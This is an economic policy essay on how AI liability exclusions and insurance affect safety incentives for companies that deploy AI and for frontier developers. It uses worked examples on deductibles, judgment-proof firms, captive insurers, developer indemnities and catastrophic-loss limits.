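Suppose barriers costing $50,000 a year would prevent an average of $100,000 a year in terrorist damage to an office tower, and the government would pay 80% of the damage. The barriers would save the tower's insurer only $20,000 a year, so it could not afford a discount large enough to persuade the owner to buy them. If the government charged the insurer a premium that fell with the risk, the insurer could pass on the whole $100,000 saving to the owner. An uninsured owner who could pay for the damage would also buy the barriers.

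Trout argues that a well-designed backstop can work like a tax on risks that private insurers cannot carry, and can raise minimum safety standards. A badly designed one creates severe moral hazard. TRIA looks closer to the badly designed kind, but critics have little evidence of actual neglect, partly because no certified attack has tested the program.

Terrorism is also unusual because attackers choose their targets. Barriers around one tower may send them to the tower next door, in which case the owner gains more from the barriers than society does. The government's intelligence work and foreign policy may affect the risk more than anything a landlord can build. Free cover for terrorism therefore probably harms safety less than free cover for chemical leaks would.

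### What should a guarantee cost?

Governments have often taken over large risks that insurers refused. Heal and Kunreuther describe several American examples. Insurers stopped covering floods after the Mississippi burst its banks in 1927, and Congress created a federal flood program in 1968. Florida set up a hurricane fund after Hurricane Andrew in 1992, and California set up an earthquake insurer after the Northridge earthquake of 1994. The state funds for leaking fuel tanks are similar.

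These guarantees change the comparison in the earlier model. Suppose the government promises to pay everything above the first $10 million if the $40 million firm has a $100 million accident.

| Arrangement | At stake | Yearly safety spending | Yearly chance of an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninsured, with no guarantee | $40m | $0.69m | 2.5% |
| Free guarantee above $10m | $10m | nothing | 5% |
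| Guarantee above $10m, priced with θ = 0.5 | $55m | $1.01m | 1.8% |

The free guarantee doubles the chance of an accident, while even a roughly priced one makes the firm safer than it would be with no cover. A flat fee would not make the firm more careful, but setting it at $4.5 million a year to cover the government's expected cost would deter some dangerous projects.

The flood program comes closest to a priced guarantee. Property owners pay premiums, and since 1990 the program has linked those premiums to what their communities do to reduce flood damage. A community must also regulate building on its floodplain before its residents can buy cover. The nuclear industry's shared layer and TRIA charge no premium in advance and offer no discount for prevention.

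If governments charge for cover, people may decline to buy it. About 30% of California homeowners had earthquake cover when the state's insurer began, but only about 15% did twelve years later. Those who go without may expect disaster aid, which is in effect a free guarantee. Governments can avoid this by making cover compulsory, as the Price-Anderson Act does for reactors.

A government could also attach safety rules to a free guarantee. The Department of Energy promises to pay for nuclear accidents caused by its contractors, and it told Congress that this supports safe practices (Department of Energy, 2023). The department was defending its own program, and its claim is believable only if its supervision of the contractors improves safety more than the promise of payment reduces it.

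Governments do not always step in. Most factories that lost their pollution insurance in the 1980s got no federal guarantee. Governments stepped in when insurers' refusal had stopped something politicians wanted, such as power stations, skyscrapers or mortgages, and the possible loss was too big for the owners to bear.

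## What do AI exclusions change for companies that use AI?

An AI exclusion can't remove a discount for using AI safely if the insurer never offered one. Lockton Re, a reinsurance broker, wrote in February 2026 that general liability insurers "do not currently model, underwrite, or price AI risks", as quoted by CSIS. Trout and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents, which act on a user's behalf instead of only answering questions, was through silent cover. In Gartner's *How is AI implementation impacting your organization's cyber insurance premium*, an online discussion among security chiefs, one wrote that AI had not affected the company's premium at all, and another was filling in an application that did not ask about AI.

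If a company pays the same premium whether or not it tests its chatbot, an AI exclusion doesn't remove any reward for testing. The exclusion does leave the company to pay for accidents itself, so a company that can afford to pay has more to gain from preventing them. This is a largely correct objection to the worry that exclusions reduce safety effort. Experience rating, which bases premiums on past claims, gives companies some reason for care even under silent cover, where the policy neither mentions nor excludes AI. But a company whose chatbot has not yet hurt anyone gets no credit for its tests.

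### What silent cover still provides

Victims have the most to lose from AI exclusions. When a company can't pay for an injury, the victim depends on the company's insurer for compensation, and an exclusion removes that money regardless of how the insurer set the premium.

Insurers could also learn from the AI claims they pay. Insurance Business' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* reports that one in five insurance professionals in a 2026 survey by the broker Gallagher said their customers had already had losses linked to AI. But under silent cover, insurers miss much of this information. The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 people in the London market in mid-2025 and found that insurers often didn't know whether a customer used AI and collected little data about it, according to CSIS.

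An insurer that excludes AI may record AI's role more often, because it has to show that AI was involved before it can refuse a claim, but it has little reason to investigate further. Victims' lawyers may start leaving AI out of their complaints so that the insurer still has to pay. EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI’s Growing Risks?* (2026) points out that in some cases, such as cyberattacks, it may be hard to prove that AI played any part.

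Without exclusions, insurers might also have paid AI claims under policies that don't mention AI, then begun to ask customers about their AI use and charge for the risk. Exclusions may not prevent that pricing. In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) expect policies that name AI risks to grow as cyber insurance did. Cyber insurance is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States alone. Gaps in older policies helped create that market, and AI exclusions could help create one for AI insurance, but only if companies notice the gap in their cover and want to fill it.

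### One injury at three companies

Suppose a chatbot tells a shopper that two cleaning products are safe to mix. The fumes damage the shopper's lungs, and the company that runs the chatbot owes $2 million. Under silent cover, the company's general liability policy would pay everything above a $10,000 deductible. Each extra dollar the company spent on testing the chatbot's answers would prevent $2 of expected harm.

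The table compares this injury at three companies: a national chain that can pay the whole $2 million, a family shop with $200,000 of assets, and a contractor that also has $200,000 and runs chatbots for other stores. Its clients require proof of AI cover, so after the exclusion the contractor buys a specialist policy with the same deductible and a θ of 0.3.

| Company | Who pays under silent cover | Gain from an extra dollar of testing | Who pays after the exclusion | Gain from an extra dollar of testing |
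|---|---|---|---|---|
| National chain | Chain $10,000, insurer $1.99 million | 1 cent | Chain $2 million | $2.00 |
| Family shop | Shop $10,000, insurer $1.99 million | 1 cent | Shop $200,000, shopper goes without $1.8 million | 20 cents |
| Contractor | Contractor $10,000, insurer $1.99 million | 1 cent | Contractor $10,000, new insurer $1.99 million | 61 cents |

None of the three companies would pay for the extra testing under silent cover, but the chain would after the exclusion. The shop also has more reason to be careful, though it still ignores any precaution that prevents less than $10 of harm for each dollar it costs. The shopper collects $200,000 from the shop instead of $2 million.

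The contractor's 61 cents is too little to make it buy the testing voluntarily, which would take a θ of about 0.5. But its new insurer could require the testing, and the contractor would agree if its contracts were worth more than the testing and the premium together. If no insurer will cover the contractor, it has to do the work without AI or lose the contracts. If the stores check only that the contractor has a general liability policy, without reading the exclusion, it can keep operating uninsured with the same weak incentive as the shop.

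The exclusion also affects whether companies use a chatbot at all. Suppose the chatbot saves $15,000 a year in wages and has a 1% yearly chance of causing the injury, so the expected harm is $20,000 a year. Under silent cover, the chain expects to pay $100 a year in deductibles, so it uses the chatbot. Without cover, it expects to lose $20,000 a year and goes back to human staff. The shop, also without cover, expects to lose only $2,000 a year and keeps the chatbot.

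Many mistakes cost much less than this. Air Canada had to pay CAD 812 after its chatbot invented a refund policy. A loss that small would fall within most deductibles, so the company would pay for it with or without an exclusion.

None of the three companies could pass much of the bill to the developer of the model behind its chatbot. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and other model providers offer similar terms, according to CSIS. If the shop pays $3,000 a year for its chatbot, it could recover at most $3,000. The main exception is that several providers promise to cover copyright and other intellectual property claims against their customers. Deployers therefore pay for faults in models they can't inspect, though they can decide which subjects a chatbot may discuss and when a person should take over.

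### The AI insurance on sale in late 2026

Companies that lose their silent cover can choose from a few specialist policies. The table lists the main ones described by CSIS and by the insurance consultant Joerg Proeve in Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*, and adds a new policy from the cyber insurer Cowbell.

| Seller | What it covers | What it uses to judge the customer |
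|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | Losses when an AI system performs below an agreed level | Its own evaluation of the system |
| Armilla | Up to $25 million for poor performance, false answers and breaches of regulations | Assessments of the AI system, which continue after the sale |
| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) | Up to $50 million for customers that pass its certification | Thousands of simulated attacks, with outside tests every quarter |
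| Testudo | Lawsuits over generative AI at medium-sized and large companies | Data on past AI lawsuits |
| Cowbell, from January 2027 | Small and medium-sized companies' own losses, and claims against them, when an AI tool goes wrong | How the company monitors its AI tools, what authority they have and which controls govern them |
| Vouch, Hartford and Hiscox | Technology companies' professional errors, with AI added by endorsement | Revenue, number of staff, industry and past claims |

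Other insurers are adding AI cover to policies customers already have. On December 2, the cyber insurer Coalition announced wording that confirms its technology, media and professional policies cover AI errors, according to Insurance Journal's *Markets/Coverages* (2026). The wording also covers bills run up by criminals who hijack a company's AI account. The start-up Harbor has raised $10 million to monitor its customers' AI agents, block harmful actions and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026).

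These policies don't fully replace silent cover. AXA XL's AI endorsement covers companies that develop or deploy their own generative AI models, but not those that use services such as ChatGPT. EconoFact notes that most AI policies are fairly narrow and often cover risks that older policies may already have covered.

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 ways that AI can cause losses with 26 insurance products and exclusions. It found that AI insurers tend to specialize in particular risks, such as worsening performance, false answers or deepfakes. A company might therefore need several policies to replace a single one that never mentioned AI. Leung and colleagues counted a risk as covered if the insurer's public material suggested it was, and they warn that a stricter standard of evidence would substantially reduce the number of covered risks.

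### Do careful users pay less?

There is little public evidence that any company has received a lower premium for using AI more safely. Insurance Thought Leadership found no public demonstration of how an insurer converts an AI test result into a price. For ordinary technology policies with an AI endorsement, insurers don't assess the AI, so θ is close to zero for precautions that have not yet affected the company's claims.

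Cowbell's approach could produce a higher θ. *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026) says that three AI factors help Cowbell assess each customer, but it does not report prices or how much a good score reduces them. Munich Re, Armilla and AIUC also collect information that they could use to set prices. They may already give discounts in private negotiations, but outsiders can't tell how large these are.

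Advertisements make discounts look more common. Kovrr's *Receive Up to a 20% Discount on Your AI Insurance Premium* promotes software that tracks a company's AI use and estimates the losses it could cause. The page doesn't name an insurer that gives the discount or a customer that has received it. Even a real 20% discount might be smaller than the reduction in risk would justify. If the contractor paid $20,000 a year for cover and its controls halved the chance of an injury, a fully risk-based premium would fall by about $10,000. A 20% discount would save it $4,000, so θ would be about 0.4.

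There is better evidence that insurers attach conditions to AI cover than that they offer discounts for safety. AIUC requires customers to pass its certification before it insures them. The voice-generation company ElevenLabs became a named policyholder in February 2026. Armilla requires ongoing assessments of model quality, according to Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge*. Beazley's underwriters ask set questions about how customers govern their AI, and make the answers a condition of cover. These requirements could improve safety even if premiums never change, but their effect on accidents is unknown.

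AI policies can also create moral hazard. Cowbell's policy pays when an AI tool acts without required approval or outside the company's controls, according to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026). In one of Cowbell's examples, a bookkeeping firm's AI agent files clients' tax returns unchecked, using outdated rates, and the clients sue. Insuring this loss gives the firm less reason to pay someone to check the returns, unless Cowbell charges more or refuses cover when nobody checks them.

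### How have companies responded?

The ISO exclusions have been available for less than a year, and nobody seems to have compared companies' safety spending before and after they received one. The evidence so far comes mostly from surveys and the trade press.

Few companies seem to have bought replacement cover. Insurance Thought Leadership calls the total premium for dedicated AI liability insurance "immaterial". Yet in a 2025 Geneva Association survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers, more than 90% said they needed cover for AI risks, and more than two-thirds would pay at least 10% more for it. An extra 10% may not be enough. A company that pays $40,000 for liability insurance would add $4,000, while the fair price for covering a 1% chance of the shopper's $2 million injury is $20,000.

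Some companies have slowed their use of AI, but it isn't clear that insurance is the reason. In one survey cited by Trout and colleagues, about 60% of business leaders had deliberately slowed their use of AI because they worried about errors. In a 2026 McKinsey survey, nearly two-thirds of respondents called security and risk concerns the main barrier to wider use of AI agents, according to TechInformed's *Aon flags AI governance gaps as insurance scrutiny rises*. Yet the share of McKinsey's respondents whose organizations regularly used AI rose from 78% in 2024 to 88% in 2025.

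CSIS expects a stronger reaction, because many businesses treat an activity they can't insure as if it were illegal. Its example is oil tankers carrying Iranian crude in 2012, which could not unload at most ports after sanctions cut off their insurance. But those ports required insurance, and the family shop can run a chatbot without any. The warning applies better to companies like the contractor, whose customers ask for proof of insurance.

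Riedenstein (2025) argues in *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* that insurers' retreat from covering AI could lead companies to add safety controls. Business advisers are already telling companies to list their AI systems, keep people in charge of important decisions and test for bias. Chubb has filed for AI exclusions, and its *Insurance Purchasing in the Age of AI* similarly tells buyers to record who is responsible for AI and to tighten their contracts with suppliers.

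This evidence shows what companies have been advised to do, not what they have done. In a Deloitte survey cited by Trout and colleagues, only one in five businesses said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. Riedenstein also expects companies to adopt clearer standards partly because insurers would then be willing to cover them, but under a blanket exclusion, adopting those standards would not get them coverage.

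Large AI suppliers have been more successful at shifting liability to other companies. In a 2025 British study, the Ada Lovelace Institute found that most businesses face standard contracts that protect large AI suppliers from liability. Small businesses rarely have the bargaining power to change these terms, and CSIS says even large ones often accept them because there are so few suppliers. These terms are bad for safety when the supplier could prevent harm more cheaply than its customer.

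Many companies may not have responded because they don't know they have lost cover. Fenwick warns that AI cover may be disappearing quietly as insurers change different policies separately. Lucas (2026) says in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that most brokers' clients have not checked their cover. Companies that haven't noticed an exclusion are no more careful than before, but the people they harm can no longer collect from the insurer. This is worse than silent cover for everyone except the insurer, and it is probably most common among small businesses.

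### Should insurers set conditions instead?

The OECD.AI essay *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* proposes that companies earn full cover by checking their data, documenting their models, testing for bias and vulnerability to attacks, and planning how to respond to incidents. Insurers could use existing standards, such as the framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The essay mentions lower premiums only as a possibility.

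The essay's main precedent is cyber insurance, which it credits with better security at countless companies. The evidence for this is mixed, and cyber insurers did best with a few controls that were easy to check. The essay also cites the insurers that guaranteed complex mortgage investments before the 2008 financial crisis without understanding them, which made the investments more attractive. This example supports refusing to cover risks that insurers don't understand at least as well as it supports the essay's argument.

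CSIS argues that insurers of earlier technologies eventually offered cover in return for safety measures, while most AI insurers are so far only withdrawing. Fire insurers, for example, founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896. State and local governments turned its codes into law, and insurers then took account of how well each community enforced them. CSIS wants governments to license independent organizations to check AI systems, so that insurers can tell which customers deserve cover. Connecticut plans to license up to five such organizations from July 2027. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the licensing idea, sponsored the CSIS research.

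CSIS also wants insurers to state whether each type of policy covers AI, excludes it or doesn't mention it. Lloyd's began requiring this for cyber risks in 2019. CSIS accepts that this would lead to some new exclusions, but companies would at least know about them. It objects to wording that excludes any "alleged" use of AI, because a company could lose its cover just because an opposing lawyer mentions AI. Using AI more safely wouldn't prevent such accusations.

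The case for exclusion is strongest where one fault could affect many customers. Lyons calls exclusions a rational response to real uncertainty, which safety conditions don't fully remove. More than 80% of companies' AI deployments depend on three model providers, according to Trout and colleagues, so a thousand customers could pass every check and still make the same claim after one provider's error. Trout and colleagues want insurers to cover more AI risk, but for now they advise excluding losses caused by failures at model providers.

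This narrower exclusion would probably reduce safety only slightly, because a deployer can do little about a fault in somebody else's model. Insurers could still cover mistakes that deployers can prevent, such as giving an agent too much authority. They would have to require customers to keep detailed records of what the AI system did, so that they could tell the two kinds of failure apart after an accident.

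Insurance that requires testing could make large companies less careful than exclusions do. In the earlier example, the uninsured chain gained $2 from each extra dollar of testing. With the contractor's policy, the chain would gain only 61 cents, so it would do only the testing its insurer required. A $1 million deductible would raise the gain to $1.30, making further testing worthwhile.

The family shop is different because it has so little to lose when uninsured. Any policy with a θ above about 0.1 would give it more reason to be careful than an exclusion does, and the injured shopper would be able to collect. Even a policy with a $100,000 limit would help the shopper, who would receive $300,000 instead of $200,000, though it would barely change the shop's incentive. According to CSIS, some insurers already put low limits on AI losses in cyber and professional policies.

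But like other judgment-proof firms, the shop is unlikely to buy a separate AI policy. Coalition's Michael Phillips argues that insurers should add explicit AI cover to existing policies rather than sell it separately. Coalition sells such policies, but the argument makes sense for small companies, which are more likely to have AI cover if it comes with insurance they already want. Coalition's new wording applies to cyber, technology and professional policies, but the shopper's injury would fall under general liability, where most of the American exclusions are.

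## What does refusal change for frontier developers?

Frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train the most capable AI models, and they can fix faults in those models that deployers can't. A shop that uses one for its chatbot, for example, can decide which questions the chatbot answers but can't change the model itself. Frontier developers are far richer than the shop, but they could also do far more harm. Refusing to insure them is most likely to reduce safety if an accident could cost more than they own, or if they overlook a risk that an insurer would charge for.

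### What insurance do developers have?

The clearest public evidence comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and sold shares to the public in November 2026. In the risk disclosures required before the sale, it warned investors that its current insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents (quoted in Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). It added that one insurer, or even the whole industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a severe incident (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*).

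Companies write such warnings partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so the warnings alone are weak evidence. But *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. OpenAI seems to be in a similar position. Trout says that neither company can buy enough cover and that insurers are "balking" at lawsuits worth billions of dollars.

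A blanket exclusion usually takes away cover that a company had. Developers have probably never had cover for a disaster costing $100 billion, so insurers' refusal barely changes their incentives. It is more useful to compare their current position with the one they might be in if insurers were willing to sell that cover.

Trout expects the largest developers to respond by insuring themselves through captives, which are insurers they own, as Google and Microsoft already do. Smaller competitors would have to pay very high premiums or go without insurance. A captive would add no outside money and no independent judgment of the risk.

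### How large an accident could a developer pay for?

Anthropic had revenue of $16.956 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about twelve times as much as a year earlier, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026) estimates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had $131 billion on hand before its share sale. The sale raised another $81.3 billion, according to *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026), though Anthropic had said that existing shareholders would sell some of the shares and keep that money. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that the whole company was worth $1.5 trillion at the sale price.

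The table compares these resources with losses of different sizes. Trout gives the costs of the NotPetya cyberattack and the coronavirus pandemic. The $100 billion AI disaster is a scenario from Trout and colleagues. That figure covers only the direct damage, and they think the wider economic loss could reach several trillion dollars.

| Loss | Cost | Share of the $131 billion on hand | Share of Anthropic's $1.5 trillion value |
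|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's copyright settlement | $1.5 billion | 1% | 0.1% |
| NotPetya cyberattack, worldwide | $10 billion | 8% | 0.7% |
| AI disaster scenario, direct damage | $100 billion | 76% | 7% |
| Coronavirus pandemic, United States only | $16 trillion | 122 times | 11 times |

Anthropic can easily afford claims of the size that developers face today. Its copyright settlement equals about eight days of its recent revenue, although a year earlier it would have exceeded a full quarter's revenue. The largest specialist AI policies have limits of about $50 million, which is less than seven hours of Anthropic's recent revenue. OpenAI also faces a growing number of lawsuits, including one from Texas that accuses it of deceiving and harming the state's residents (Klibanoff, 2026, *Texas Attorney General Sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*). If insurers exclude claims like these, a wealthy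 developer has at least as much reason to prevent them as it would with insurance, because it pays the whole cost itself.

But a pandemic could make even a $1.5 trillion developer judgment-proof, like the family shop. If a terrorist used its model to create a disease as costly as COVID-19, and a court held the developer fully liable, the company could cover less than a tenth of the American losses.

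Losses of around $100 billion are harder to classify. Anthropic's owners would bear the full cost if the company could pay by spending its cash and selling new shares. But a disaster might drive away its customers, and much of its value depends on future growth. Rijo reports that Anthropic has committed about $895 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. That is almost seven times the cash it held before the sale. If demand for Claude collapsed, suppliers would still want to be paid, and victims might have to compete with them for the same money.

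Trout mentions that developers could also become judgment-proof if investors lose confidence before any accident. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million in one quarter, mainly because it rented $5 billion of extra computing at short notice and recorded $2 billion in costs for matching donations. It is nowhere near bankruptcy, but a developer that looks able to pay for a disaster today might not be able to in two years.

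### What would a $20 billion policy change?

Suppose insurers offered a developer $20 billion of cover for a catastrophe. That is more than the $16.3 billion available for an American nuclear accident, and far more than anyone sells for AI. Trout and colleagues think AI policies could reach limits in the billions by 2030, but only if insurers work together to collect data and set standards.

The next table uses the earlier model with θ = 0.5, so the premium reflects half of any change in the developer's risk. It includes only what the owners could lose by paying damages, and leaves out the small effect of having already paid the premium.

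| Developer's value | Harm from an accident | At stake with the policy | At stake without it | Effect of refusing cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.5 trillion | $1.5 billion | $0.75 billion | $1.5 billion | Doubles the stake |
| $1.5 trillion | $100 billion | $90 billion | $100 billion | Raises it by 11% |
| $1.5 trillion | $16 trillion | $1,510 billion | $1,500 billion | Lowers it by 0.7% |
| $5 billion | $100 billion | $15 billion | $5 billion | Lowers it by two-thirds |

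Refusing to insure the largest developers hardly matters in a catastrophe. Even if θ were 1, losing the policy would reduce the $1.5 trillion developer's stake in the $16 trillion disaster by only 1.3%. The theory favors insurance when a developer is judgment-proof, as this one would be in a disaster that large, but the policy is too small to cover much of the shortfall.

The policy would also do little to reward a developer for making the worst disasters smaller. Suppose an emergency plan would cut the harm from $16 trillion to $8 trillion. The owners would still lose everything, and the insurer would still pay its full $20 billion. Neither gains from the plan, so the insurer has no reason to offer a discount for it.

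Insurance would improve the $5 billion developer's incentives much more, but like other judgment-proof firms, it probably wouldn't buy the policy unless customers or the law required it. If the yearly chance of an accident were 1%, a fair premium would be $200 million a year, or 4% of the company's value.

### Would premiums slow the race to release?

A developer may take too little care even if it can pay for every accident. Trout lists several reasons, the first being that a race for market share pushes developers to spend on new capabilities rather than safety. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic told investors in a filing that it might delay, restrict or cancel a model if testing raised concerns, and that this could hurt its market position. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that Anthropic will not slow down on its own.

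Suppose another month of testing would cut the chance of a $100 billion accident by one percentage point, saving $1 billion on average. The delay would cost the developer $2 billion in profit, of which $1.8 billion would go to its rivals. Society would lose only the other $0.2 billion, so the testing is worth doing. But the developer would lose $2 billion to save $1 billion, so it would skip the testing.

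A premium that matched the developer's risk exactly would not change this decision. With $20 billion of cover, taking more care would save the developer $0.2 billion in premium and $0.8 billion in uninsured losses, the same $1 billion total as without insurance. The premium reflects the harm an accident would do, but not the business a careful developer loses to its rivals.

An insurer that covered every developer could do better by requiring the same test from all of them. If they all waited a month, none would gain much business from the others, so each would have good reason to accept the delay. But the insurer would need a way to make them agree. Cyber insurers could insist on better security partly because some customers would have lost contracts without a policy. A $1.5 trillion company that could manage without a $20 billion policy might refuse the test.

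Trout makes a different case for premiums. Even if an insurer can't tell a careful developer from a careless one, it can charge more to a developer that runs more AI systems, which would slow the whole industry. This is sound in principle, but only a large premium would have that effect. At a 1% yearly chance of a claim, a fair price for the $20 billion policy is about 0.3% of Anthropic's recent revenue. Even a tenfold markup for uncertainty would raise it to only 3%. That might deter a small developer, but it probably wouldn't delay a large, fast-growing one.

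### Research and reputation

Trout also argues that developers spend too little on safety research because their rivals can copy the results. Suppose $300 million of research would reduce expected losses by $100 million at each of four developers. No developer would pay for it alone, although together they would save $400 million. An insurer would have to cover at least three-quarters of their losses to recover the cost of the research. Limits of $20 billion are therefore probably too low to solve this problem when most of the expected harm comes from larger disasters, because insurers would cover too small a share of the losses. The developers could also share the cost directly, without insurance.

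A similar problem affects the industry's reputation. Trout worries about an AI accident that would damage every developer, as Three Mile Island damaged the whole nuclear industry. Each developer would like to prevent such an accident but would rather leave the work to the others. If a rival's accident cut Anthropic's value by 10%, Anthropic's shareholders would lose $150 billion. The rival's liability insurer would not pay for that loss, so the rival's premium would not reflect it.

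Trout wants developers to form a mutual insurer. Its members would set common standards and inspect one another, and no single member would control the board. The US McCarran-Ferguson Act already exempts insurers from much of federal antitrust law, but not from the ban on boycotts, so the mutual couldn't exclude a developer arbitrarily.

But a mutual could make its members less careful if it priced their risks badly. If five similar developers shared every loss equally, a member that caused a $10 billion accident would pay only $2 billion of it. Inspections would have to make up for that member's much weaker incentive to prevent accidents. Nuclear plant owners inspected each other effectively, but they had far more than shared insurance to motivate them, and their reactors changed more slowly than AI models do.

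### Rescue and optimism

Trout also asks whether AI developers might be too big to fail. The more other companies depend on a developer, the harder it may be for a government to let it collapse. Anthropic has committed about $121 billion to Google's cloud business alone. Suppliers with this much at risk could press for a rescue after an expensive accident.

A rescue weakens the incentive for care only if owners and managers expect to keep something. If the government paid the victims but let the shareholders lose everything, the shareholders would have as much to lose as before. A private premium could correct only part of the problem, because an insurer whose coverage is limited to $20 billion has no reason to charge for damage above that limit, which the government would pay for.

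Premiums have the clearest advantage when founders are too optimistic. Trout argues that young companies tend to neglect rare disasters, and that the developer most willing to race ahead is probably the one that most underestimates the danger. Suppose the true chance of a $100 billion accident is 1% a year, but the most optimistic developer puts it at 0.25%. Without insurance, it acts as if it had only $25 billion at stake. With a $20 billion policy and θ of 0.5, it would act as if it had $30 billion at stake, because its premium gives it a $10 billion incentive and it still counts a quarter of the uninsured $80 billion. Refusing cover would therefore make this developer less careful, even though it could pay for the whole accident.

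A developer that is optimistic about the risk may not want the policy. A fair premium would be $200 million a year, but the developer would think the cover was worth only $50 million. It would probably decline and blame the insurer for exaggerating the risk. Insurance would help most if investors or customers insisted on it, or if the developer wanted it for some other reason.

It is also unclear how much developers underestimate the danger. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic must therefore be aware of the risk, but it may still give it too little weight when a rival is about to release a better model. Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety.

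Trout accepts that insurers could remain much less informed than the developers they cover. An insurer can teach a landfill operator about leaks because it has studied many landfills, but there are only a few frontier developers to learn from. Outside evaluators could provide some of an insurer's independent judgment without selling insurance, and Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to accept evaluators working inside the company.

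### How exclusions on deployers could reach developers

Insurers that refuse to cover a developer's customers can affect the developer, even if they never insure it. For example, if the family shop's insurer won't pay for the shopper's injury, the shopper's lawyer has more reason to sue the developer. Its contract may limit what the shop can recover from it, but the shopper never signed that contract. The shopper would still have to persuade a court that the developer was at fault.

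Deployers could also ask developers to take back some of the risk. Suppose a bank expects to lose $300,000 a year from a model's errors, and its insurer stops covering them. The developer could prevent half of those losses for $50,000, but it has little direct reason to while the bank pays for them. If the developer agreed to reimburse the bank (an indemnity), it would gain a net $100,000 by fixing the model. The insurer's exclusion would then have moved the losses to the company that could reduce them at the lowest cost.

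Anthropic has already given some customers indemnities with no upper limit, according to Sellers. These may mostly concern copyright claims, which AI suppliers commonly promise to cover. The largest customers have the best chance of getting more than that. Rijo reports that about 250 customers paid Anthropic more than $10 million in the year to September 2026, and more than 11,900 paid at least $100,000.

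A rich developer might even be better placed than an insurer to carry the risk of one fault affecting everyone, because it can fix the fault, though it can't spread the cost any better. If a fault cost each of those 11,900 customers $1 million, the total would be $11.9 billion, or about 9% of the money Anthropic had before its share sale.

However, developers have little need to offer better terms while demand is so strong. By September 2026, customers Anthropic had a year earlier were spending about nine times as much, according to Rijo. That was during the first nine months in which American insurers could use the new exclusions. Sales might have grown faster without the exclusions, but there is no sign that uninsured customers have forced developers to compete on safety.

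Insurers could apply more direct pressure by charging deployers less for using safer models. Trout and colleagues want premiums to reflect the details of each AI system, and suggest that insurers work with developers to track how policyholders use the models. An insurer with a blanket exclusion doesn't need to do either. But the discount would have to be substantial to influence a large developer. If each of Anthropic's 11,900 largest customers saved $5,000 a year by using Claude, the total would be about $60 million, less than 0.1% of Anthropic's yearly revenue at its recent rate.

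Refusing to cover anyone who used a poorly tested model would have a bigger effect, at least on customers that need insurance. But Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude failures at model providers. An insurer that does so will save little when a developer fixes its model, so it has little reason to demand the fix. The exclusion may be necessary to protect the insurer, but it removes the most promising way for deployers' insurance to influence developers' behavior.

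### Would a court make the developer pay?

The examples so far have assumed that a developer must pay for the harm it causes, which is far from certain. If a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital, a court may have to divide responsibility among the criminal, the hospital, the company that supplied the AI tool and the developer of the model. Trout notes that a California bill would have clarified developers' liability for certain catastrophes, but the governor vetoed it. California later passed a law that requires major developers to report their safeguards and protects whistleblowers.

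Suppose a developer's model helps to cause a $100 billion disaster, and the developer has a one in five chance of having to pay for it. Its average liability is $20 billion. An insurer would base its premium on that same $20 billion, so the premium couldn't give the developer a reason to care about the other $80 billion.

Clearer liability would therefore strengthen developers' incentives whether or not they had insurance. Trout favors strict liability for catastrophes, which would also give insurers less reason to argue about blame.

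### Reasons for care that don't depend on insurance

Losing customers' trust could cost a large developer more than any insurer would pay. If an accident permanently cut Anthropic's share price by 10%, its owners would lose $150 billion, more than seven times the $20 billion policy. They would bear this loss with or without insurance, so refusing cover would not weaken this incentive to prevent accidents. But concern for reputation protects people only if investors expect the public to trace the harm to the right company. It also gives a developer less reason to stop a very large disaster from getting worse once its reputation is ruined.

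Governments can require care directly, and a developer's own rules may encourage it. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that a trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, can elect a majority of the board. Mowshowitz thinks the trust is a good governance body but not a safety body, and notes that the founders and employees together can overrule it. It is hard to know how much these arrangements will improve safety under pressure, but insurers' refusal doesn't change them.

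These incentives make it less likely that an exclusion would cause a major developer to cut its safety budget, but that budget may still be too small. A developer could spend billions protecting its reputation and still neglect a danger that would mostly harm people who have never used its products.

### Harm that no insurer could pay for

Some disasters cannot be insured. If an AI system killed everyone, nobody would be left to make a claim, so the insurer would never have to pay. Even an insurer that took this danger seriously would therefore have no reason to include it in a premium. θ is zero for the extinction part of the risk, however good the insurer's models are.

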